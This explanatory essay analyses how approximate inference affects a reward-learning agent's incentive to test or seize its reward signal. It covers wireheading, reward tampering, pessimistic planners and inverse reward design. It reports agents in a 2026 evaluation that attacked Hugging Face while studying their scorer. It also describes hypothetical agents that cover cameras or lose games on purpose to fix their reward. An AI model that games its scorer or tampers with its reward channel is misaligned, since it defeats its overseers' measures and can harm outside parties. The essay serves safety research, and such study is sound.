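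Another difficulty is that many systems receive no reward while they are in use. An agent that cannot see its reward learns nothing from covering the camera. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the relevant signal is any observation the agent treats as evidence about its goal. His example is a chat assistant whose user occasionally says something like "perfect, that's great". The assistant could be certain that its goal is to hear such words but uncertain about what produces them, including whether it could interfere with what the microphone picks up. He also expects agents that never see reward after training to be of limited use in some settings, because they cannot correct a mistaken idea of what they are meant to do.

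The length of training episodes also affects whether a network learns to run tests. A network trained in 20-step episodes would learn to skip a ten-step test, because the test does not gain enough reward over a short horizon to be worthwhile. Zintgraf and colleagues note that designers can make the planning horizon cover several episodes instead of one, as Cohen's 50 plays do. A developer who wants an agent to explore well across many attempts has reason to choose the longer horizon.

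### Does capability restore exact behaviour?

Most of the approximations described so far make an agent less likely to test, at least over part of the range of beliefs. If those effects come from poor inference, competition and more computation might remove them. Cohen holds a version of this view. He told Hear This Idea that an agent will be less capable if it becomes convinced of one of several hypotheses that its past experience could not distinguish. In his example, which resembles CoinRun, an agent has always found the star on the right and now sees it on the left. It should try whichever goal seems more plausible, the star or the right-hand side, then immediately adjust to the reward it gets. He also expects better training algorithms to discard policies that earn less reward, and failures to find the best policy to become rarer as agents advance.

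The interviewers raised a counterexample that Turner also uses, that evolution did not make people aim to pass on their genes. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and acts only on what real organisms do. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world can improve the policy in imagined situations, including ones that have hardly occurred.

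Imagined training would not settle whether reward depends on the camera's view, though. To generate an episode in which the agent covers the lens, the learned model has to predict the resulting reward, which ordinary data leave open. A model that had learned the world-state hypothesis would generate episodes in which the card does not increase reward, and a policy trained on them would learn to leave the camera alone. More imagined episodes would strengthen whichever hypothesis the model started with.

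Competition between developers also favors agents that are useful to companies, which may not be the agents that receive the most reward. An agent that seizes its reward channel gets a perfect score but is worthless to its company. Companies benefit from agents that can judge when information is worth gathering, as in the slot-machine example that Ni and colleagues used for their method, and this general ability could carry over to the reward channel. But companies also have an incentive to train away any visible interference with the channel.

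Exact inference can be safer than approximate inference. An agent with a small ensemble can test rival explanations of its reward at a belief where the exact agent would just work, and more accurate inference would make the ensemble agent safer. More computation brings an agent's beliefs closer to the exact posterior, but in ordinary operation the exact posterior leaves the odds between matched explanations unchanged from the prior.

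### Amortized inference in the Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to use this convergence to make AI safer. Cohen also set out the box and the camera. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Its world model would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, under a prior that favours short theories, as AIXI's does. Its inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories.

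Exact averaging is impossible because the number of possible explanations grows exponentially. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a neural network to estimate the average directly, using methods such as generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce candidates with probability proportional to a given score. Here the score is an explanation's prior times its likelihood, and the method does not require summing it over all explanations. At scale, even the likelihood under a single explanation takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so the network may have to approximate it. Unlike a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights, this system is one network that generates a distribution over explanations.

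Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping rival explanations, because when several explain the data equally well, the network scores just as well by putting all its belief in one. Their training objective has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities, so a network that dropped one of two equally good explanations would fall short of it. If two such explanations disagree about whether an action is harmful, they want the system to report the average probability of harm.

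They claim that the approximation error shrinks as computation grows, until the outputs converge on the correct probabilities. A network that imitates human answers can improve only as far as its supply of examples allows, but their inference machine trains on examples generated by its own world model, so only computation limits it. They expect two kinds of error when computation is finite.

- **Missed theories.** The network may never come across a good theory during training, and so give it almost no probability. They compare the search to a visually impaired person who looks for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories as candidates, though this cannot guarantee that nothing is missing.
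- **Wrong details.** The network may find a theory but get its details or its probability slightly wrong. They call the resulting doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation can reduce it without more data. They suggest estimating its size and using stricter safety thresholds where it is large.

For the two explanations of reward, missing a theory is the more serious error. A world model that lacks the signal hypothesis still fits every ordinary reading perfectly, so nothing in the data would show that a theory was missing. Starting from human theories would help, because people have already written about the signal hypothesis.

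Limited computation can also change the odds between theories that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues explain that an inference machine will tend to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory takes a lot of computation to apply, which lowers the theory's probability. They see this as one reason scientists use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. Suppose the machine understates the probability of each reading by 1 percent under the signal hypothesis but not under the world-state hypothesis. Over 1,000 readings, this error would multiply the odds against the signal hypothesis by about 23,000, even though the readings contain no evidence either way. If the world-state hypothesis were the harder one to compute, the same error would favour the signal hypothesis by the same amount.

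With enough computation, the system would be as uncertain about matched explanations as the exact Bayesian agent, but it would gain no reward from testing them. The proposal's safety therefore depends on the system having no goals. Bengio and colleagues say that people could use its predictions to design experiments, and anyone who attached a reward-maximizing planner to it would have something close to the exact agent. They also acknowledge that researchers have tried these inference methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks far smaller than the leading AI models.

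### How well language models keep track of beliefs

Developers already build agents from language models, whose beliefs about a task are held in their context windows and activations. These models were not trained on a known set of tasks with a known exact solution, so researchers have to measure whether they update like a Bayesian agent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule when given new evidence. This gives some support to the view that approximate agents become more like exact ones as they become more capable.

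Later, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on identifying a hidden truth by choosing experiments. After only a few experiments, their probabilities diverged strongly from those of an exact Bayesian calculation on the same evidence. In both test environments, the models' own updates lowered the final success rate by at least 30 percent compared with an agent that used exact updates. Letting the models reason at length before answering reduced the gap substantially, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten experiments. The models generally set up Bayes' rule correctly but then made arithmetic errors. More computation or a calculator could fix such errors, which also supports the view that exact behaviour returns as models become more capable.

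Another failure would matter more for matched hypotheses: an agent's beliefs can drift in a predictable direction without evidence. A Bayesian agent avoids this because its beliefs obey the conservation of expected evidence, or martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that earlier experiments by Falck and colleagues, on simple synthetic data, found that modern language models violate this property. In ordinary operation, p should not move. If drift raised it from 1 percent to 2 percent, an agent that otherwise planned like the exact one in the worked example would begin to test its camera without any evidence to justify the change.

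Agents on long tasks also need to store beliefs, because the full record eventually becomes too long to use well. Many do this by writing a summary. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-BRACE* that a free-form summary reduces the agent's belief to a single best guess. If the summary said "reward equals the number on the box", the agent would become a point-estimate planner even if the underlying model could weigh both explanations.

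One alternative trains one model to maintain a list of short claims and another to choose actions. Each claim has one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "doubtful" to "unknown". The second model sees the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the full history. In three text-based games, the average success rate was 72.8 percent with one small language model and 79.3 percent with another. These rates were 14.5 and 5.3 percentage points higher than those of the strongest comparable agent that received the same reward but had no belief list. The labels became more accurate during each episode. Their Brier score, which measures the error of probability estimates, fell from 0.40 to 0.28.

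The designers also specified which topics the list must cover, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. Singh and colleagues leave to future work how an agent could discover such topics by itself in open-ended settings. An agent whose list had no entry for the source of its reward might have nowhere to record a smudge on the lens. Because the part that chooses actions never sees the old observations, it could not recover the evidence later. Removing the fixed topics lowered performance only slightly, so designers might not notice in ordinary tests whether a list can hold both explanations.

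An agent can record its beliefs in a structured form without updating them by Bayesian inference. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), records an updated belief each time it uses a tool. According to the paper, the agent does not perform Bayesian inference in any technical sense, since it calculates no likelihoods and has no formal posterior. Its entries are notes that may help the model reason consistently.

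Without an explicit structure for its beliefs, an agent may run tests and never state what it concluded. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a research agent that always moved from a hypothesis to a test, and from a test to evidence 61 percent of the time. It then moved on to more hypotheses or tests without writing down a belief and revising it. An agent like this could experiment on its reward channel and leave an operator no written record of how much its beliefs had changed.

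A model's behaviour can also differ from its beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated agents' beliefs in text-based grid worlds by asking them and by examining their internal activations. The agents often represented the relevant facts and the values of their options more reliably than their behaviour suggested. A language model could therefore represent both explanations of its reward, and even the value of a test to distinguish them, without running the test. There is also a risk that better training will close this gap and an agent will start acting on beliefs it has held for some time.

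### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The nonprofit evaluator METR sent researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing answer keys.

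The finding shows that current agents will put great effort into learning about the process that judges them, which many readers of Cohen's argument might have thought far-fetched. It is much weaker evidence that the agents weighed two explanations of their reward. They already treated passing the scorer as the aim and were unsure only how to do it, so they did their research assuming something like the signal hypothesis. An agent testing the two explanations would try to find out whether its reward depended on passing the scorer or on doing the task.

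The circumstances also make the motive hard to generalize. METR reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they could not have passed honestly. They also held a false belief about what the scorer checked, which put them far from the exact agent's accurate beliefs. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data did not capture all of the activity. A clearer test would give agents tasks they can complete honestly and an easy, harmless way to learn whether the scorer's result ever differs from actual success on the task, then record how often they use it before starting work.

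## Agents meant to be restrained by uncertainty

An agent that maximizes its average reward has a reason to experiment when it is uncertain where its reward comes from. Several safety proposals instead use this uncertainty to restrain the agent, by having it avoid any plan that would go badly under an explanation it still finds plausible. Such an agent has to keep considering both explanations of its reward. An approximation that drops one of them removes a reward maximizer's motive to test, but it also removes a cautious agent's reason to avoid plans that would go badly under the dropped explanation.

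The table gives the total reward of each plan in the 1,000-step example. The averages use p = 84 percent, the agent's belief after the earlier smudge on the lens.

| Plan | If the signal hypothesis is true | If the world-state hypothesis is true | Average at p = 84% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Test, then act on the result | 990 | 594 | 927 | 594 |
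| Seize at once | 1,000 | 0 | 840 | 0 |

A reward maximizer tests because testing has the highest average, while a cautious planner works because working has the highest worst case. The worst case does not depend on p as long as both hypotheses remain in the planner's set, so the smudge does not change what the planner does.

Suppose the cautious planner represents its beliefs with an ensemble of five independent draws from the posterior. At p = 84 percent, all five draws are the signal hypothesis 42 percent of the time, and the planner then sees no bad outcome from seizing and seizes at once. This happens 17 percent of the time with ten draws and 3 percent with twenty. If all members share a single draw half the time, the probability for five members rises to 63 percent, and adding members cannot bring it below 42 percent. An agent that makes five new independent draws for every episode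 has a 93 percent chance of seizing within five episodes.

At p = 5 percent, the same loss does no harm. The cautious planner works unless all five draws give the signal hypothesis, which almost never happens. The reward maximizer tests less often than it would with the exact posterior.

### Pessimism over plausible world-models

Cohen and Hutter define a cautious planner for an unknown environment. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until they hold more than a share β of the posterior. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

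$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here 𝓜^β is the set of world-models the agent keeps, and V is the expected reward of policy π if world-model ν is true. An agent with β at 99 percent is "99% pessimistic". A 0% pessimistic agent keeps only its most probable world-model, so it is the point-estimate planner.

In the example with two hypotheses, a 99% pessimist works until p passes 99 percent and then seizes without a test. A second smudge would be enough, because it would raise p to 99.8 percent. A 95% pessimist would already seize at p = 96 percent, where an exact reward maximizer would still test. Dropping the least probable 5 percent of the posterior is itself an approximation, and here it makes the pessimist less cautious than the exact maximizer.

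Cohen and Hutter discuss seizing in an appendix. They argue that a pure Bayesian agent would benefit from an experiment, while a pessimist would notice that, under the benign model, seizing would not satisfy the operators and so has little value. They call this argument informal, and write that reassuring arguments like it should be held to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

Two hypotheses alone do not rule out a test that loses the agent no reward. Suppose the agent can hold up a card for a few steps and keep working. Under the world-state hypothesis it still earns 600, so testing and working have the same worst case. Testing can't have a better worst case, because no plan earns more than 600 if the world-state hypothesis is true. But Cohen and Hutter's agent breaks ties arbitrarily, so it might run the test.

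Their main safety theorem closes this gap with a larger set of world-models. Take any event E that has never happened, such as the agent covering its own camera. For the true world-model μ there is a pessimistic twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 for ever afterwards. Past data cannot separate the twin from the original, so their odds stay at the prior odds, written c_E. As long as the twin is in the agent's set, causing E has a worst case of 0. The agent then chooses something else or, if every option has a worst case of 0, asks a human mentor to choose. The theorem puts a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time:

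$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world-model. The designers do not have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as their set of world-models is rich enough to include the twin. Accidents such as a smudge do not rule out the twin, because it predicts them as well as the signal hypothesis does.

But the twin's weight is small. If the twin takes ten more bits to describe than the true model, c_E is about one in a thousand. With w(μ) at one half, a 99 percent guarantee then requires a β of about 99.9995 percent. An ensemble of independent draws would need about 3,000 members for a 95 percent chance of including a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand, and an ensemble of five would include it about 0.5 percent of the time. A variational approximation that collapses onto the most probable hypothesis would also leave it out.

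Poor inference also makes the agent ask for help less often. At each step, the agent samples a world-model and a guess at the mentor's policy from its posterior, and calculates the value the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Removing models from the set it takes the worst case over can raise the worst-case value but never lower it. If its ensemble contains only the signal hypothesis, the agent expects the maximum reward, which no mentor could beat, so it never defers.

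Cohen and Hutter prove that the exact agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that its requests for help die out. They concede that the design is intractable, but expect better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning to help. Whether they would depends on the heuristics, because this safety result relies on improbable world-models that never improve a prediction, and good prediction needs only the most probable ones. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and colleagues later listed risk aversion among the approaches they had concerns about.

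### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, which the robot should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice trains a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava. Alice's reward function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that takes it literally might drive straight in.

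The robot instead infers a posterior over the reward weights w that Alice might have meant:

$$P(w\mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{\kappa\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

- w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, and M̃ is the training environment.
- φ̃ is the average amount of each feature, such as grass, that a robot optimizing w̃ meets in training.
- κ is how good a reward designer the robot takes Alice to be.
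- Z̃(w) adds up the exponential term over every reward function that Alice could have written.

Training contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is 0 and the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. If two sensors always agree in training, as the box and the camera do, the evidence determines only the sum of their weights. The robot therefore keeps both explanations of its reward, even though Alice wrote down only one.

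Calculating Z̃(w) exactly is impractical because every term requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of possible reward functions. The other infers the reward as if the robot had watched κ demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment.

They tested both in a grid world called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In one version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the robot went to the target both sensors agreed on. In a harder version, each square gave the robot 50 numbers, none of which directly indicated lava. The inference still steered the robot away from lava and did substantially better than taking the written reward literally.

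Both methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, and the sorting made it harder for the robot to recover the uncertainty. The character-recognition program behind the camera has a similar effect, because it turns an image of a hand-held card into a plain number before the agent sees it.

The posterior restrains the robot only if its planner uses the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing the average reward over the posterior gives the same plans as using its mean. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) nevertheless uses this method, with samples drawn from the posterior. The Lavaland robot instead plans for the worst case among its samples, chosen either once for the whole route or separately at every step. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward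 Design* (2023) lists the same two options.

The step-by-step version was substantially more robust, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to approximate inference. Worst-case planning over a whole route needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every type of ground, while the step-by-step version can use a different pessimistic sample for each type. Suppose a route includes four unfamiliar types, and each sample independently rates each type as dangerous with probability one half. With ten samples, the step-by-step planner recognizes all four dangers 99.6 percent of the time, but at least one sample rates all four as dangerous only 48 percent of the time.

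A planner that optimizes for the worst case also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change which plan has the best worst case. The same change does not affect a planner that averages. Of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features of the training environment worked best. With that reference point, their robot prefers routes that resemble what it saw in training, which in the box-and-camera problem means leaving the lens alone.

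A factorized approximation could undo this restraint. In the earlier example, with one weight on the box and another on the camera, it shrank the standard deviation of the camera's weight from 0.71 to 0.03, around a mean of 0.5. Suppose that honest work yields a reward of 0.4 a step, that covering the camera with a card showing 1 would leave the box at 0, and that the planner judges a plan by its value two standard deviations below the mean. Covering the camera then scores about −0.9 a step under the exact posterior. Under the factorized one it scores 0.44, which is more than honest work yields, so the planner covers the camera.

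Inverse reward design removes the motive to test in another way. The robot's evidence about what the designer meant is the reward function the designer wrote, so a smudge or a card over a camera does not change its beliefs about that. This protection weakens if the robot can ask the designer questions, because the answers would have to reach it through some channel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be key, partly because a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as lava. Cohen argues in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that changing the kind of information an agent gets about its goal does not solve the problem, because the agent may always suppose that its goal is to control that information.

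The method also fails if the true reward is not among the robot's candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the robot has a prior over true rewards and can approximately compute a posterior. If no candidate distinguishes the number on the box from the number in the image, the robot will lack the doubt meant to restrain it, even with an exact posterior.

### Value reinforcement learning

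Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrain the agent with a rule about its own beliefs. Wireheading is a common name for seizing the reward signal. Their agent tries to satisfy an unknown utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the world, and it uses its reward as evidence about that function. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B predicts what will happen, including the reward r that the agent will observe in state s.
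- C gives the probability of each possible utility function, and so the probability that state s is truly worth r.

In ordinary operation B and C should agree. If the agent covers its camera with a 1, B predicts a reward of 1, while C still reflects how good the world would be. The agent may therefore take an action only if, for every state s that the action might lead to and every reward r,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

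Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this constraint ranks its actions by how good the resulting states are according to its current beliefs about the utility function. It therefore gains nothing by distorting the evidence, so the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as wireheading.

Without the constraint, the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximizer. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another function, under which losing is worth 1. Not losing is worth 0 under both. The unconstrained program loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 in a lost game is possible only under the second function, so the program becomes certain of that function and values the outcome at 1. With the constraint, the program values losing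 at −1/3, so it tries not to lose.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, 7 possible rewards and 10 utility functions. The ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the highest reward. The constrained agent chose only from permitted actions. Under most settings, these led only to states with an undistorted sensor.

The constraint rules out testing as well as seizing, because B and C differ about the card even if the agent holds it up only once. It also requires B and C to be exactly equal, which two networks that learn them separately will almost never achieve. Honest work would then break the constraint too, so the agent might have no permitted action, although Everitt and Hutter assume that it always has at least one.

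A designer would have to accept small disagreements. Let τ be the largest difference allowed between the probabilities that B and C give to any set of rewards. Everitt and Hutter show that the agent's value for an action, before the constraint, equals the reward it expects to observe. The gap between this and the value according to C is

$$\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}\big(B(r\mid s)-C(r\mid s)\big)\,r$$

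If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most τ. With τ at 0.05, distorting the signal can make an action look at most 0.05 better than C rates it. Two networks that typically differ by 0.05 on honest work would need a slack of at least 0.05.

The bound assumes that C is right. An agent that searches many actions for the highest reward will tend to find the states where C errs in the agent's favour. If C mistakenly gives a covered camera a 95 percent chance of being worth 1, the disagreement with B is only 0.05. The rule then permits covering the camera, and the agent gains 0.4 a step over honest work, which yields 0.6.

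Collapse onto a single explanation can also defeat the constraint. Suppose that B and C each keep only one hypothesis about what covering the camera brings. If one keeps the signal hypothesis and the other the world-state hypothesis, they disagree and the rule forbids covering the lens. If both keep the world-state hypothesis, the rule permits the card, but the agent expects to gain nothing from it. If both keep the signal hypothesis, they agree that the card is worth 1 and the agent covers the lens. If each has a 30 percent chance of collapsing onto the signal hypothesis, both would do so 9 percent of the time when the collapses are independent. Two networks with the same inductive bias and the same data could both do so up to 30 percent of the time, so learning the two beliefs separately is safer if their errors differ.

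Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B instead, by finding a few states in which the sensor is certainly undistorted and solving equations that make C and B agree in those states. Two such states were enough in their simulation. But in the box-and-camera problem, the two explanations give the same reward in every undistorted state. The equations then determine the combined probability of the two explanations, but how that probability is divided between them depends on the method used to solve the equations.

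They prove the result only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave open how sensitive it is to approximate agreement. They acknowledge that some utility functions directly value a distorted sensor. The designer could exclude the signal hypothesis by restricting the candidates to functions that ignore the sensor, but would have to know which part of the agent's internal state represents the sensor.

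### Which incentives a design can remove

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares agent designs using causal diagrams. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. This holds however capable the agent is, but a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

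They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, from tampering with its input, for example by putting a card in front of the camera. The table lists their main remedies.

| Design | Incentive that remains | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges future states by its current reward function and plans as if that function will keep guiding it | None to influence the reward function | The function has no direct effect on the world and scores only states |
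| The same, but the agent anticipates that its reward function may change | To preserve the current function | As above, and the function carries no information about how the world works |
| The agent learns the intended reward directly from what users tell it | To make the users' data more informative | The designer specifies how the data relate to the intended reward |
| The agent uses the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed safe policy | To learn what that function would have been | The agent can predict how users would have responded |
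| The reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world, and the agent ignores future changes to its predictive model | None to influence the predictive model | The reward function is fixed and reads the beliefs correctly |

An agent that learns the intended reward directly keeps some of the exact agent's curiosity, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate a user to find out more. They also call the method highly sensitive to the agent's beliefs. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from data how users' messages relate to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship. If the designer assumes that users are roughly rational, the specified relationship does not describe messages the agent has tampered with. An agent that approximates inference badly could also judge a genuine correction uninformative and ignore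 it.

The remedy for input tampering is to score the agent's beliefs, because an agent that covers its camera knows it did so, and its belief about the box does not rise. This depends on the agent remembering what it did. Suppose the agent stops working and holds a card in front of the camera, and the box falls to 0.4. If the agent's stored summary has an even chance of leaving out the card, its later beliefs put the box at 1 half the time and at 0.4 the other half. The average score is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for honest work. An agent that can predict its own forgetting then has a reason to cover the camera, which an agent with exact beliefs would not have.

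Cohen objects that the remedy needs a known environment, which means people would have to build a perfect world-model by hand and give it to the agent. Without that model, he expects the agent to create other agents that gain power and feed it whatever observations score highest. He also thinks tampering with the reward function is not a real problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent that knows its reward function doesn't need to model it as something it could change.

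Everitt and colleagues allow for unknown environments, provided that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. Cohen's objection is strongest against their condition that the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. If people train that function only on ordinary operation, it could learn to score either the agent's belief about the box or its belief about the camera's view. In the second case, the agent would have a reason to cover the camera.

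### Approximations and decision rules together

The table below compares two agents in the 1,000-step example with the ten-step test. One maximizes average reward and tests when its beliefs make the test valuable enough. The other is a 99% pessimist that chooses by the worst case. "Seizes" means the agent seizes without testing. A reward maximizer that tests goes on to seize if the reward follows the card. The first row follows Cohen and Hutter's informal argument. Entries marked (d) come from the example's arithmetic, not from a published result.

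| What the agent keeps of its beliefs | Reward maximizer, p = 5% | Reward maximizer, p = 84% | Cautious planner, p = 5% | Cautious planner, p = 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, or a memory that tracks it | tests | tests | works | works |
| Point estimate, or a summary with one best guess | works (d) | seizes (d) | works (d) | seizes (d) |
| Factorized approximation, reverse divergence | works, but seizes if stuck on the less probable hypothesis (d) | seizes, but works if stuck on the less probable hypothesis (d) | works, but seizes if stuck on the less probable hypothesis (d) | seizes, but works if stuck on the less probable hypothesis (d) |
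| Factorized approximation, forward divergence, with seizing valued by the source of reward | works (d) | seizes (d) | works (d) | works (d) |
| Five independent draws | tests 23% of the time, otherwise works (d) | seizes 42% of the time, otherwise tests (d) | works (d) | seizes 42% of the time, otherwise works (d) |
| One draw per episode | seizes in 5% of episodes (d) | seizes in 84% of episodes (d) | seizes in 5% of episodes (d) | seizes in 84% of episodes (d) |
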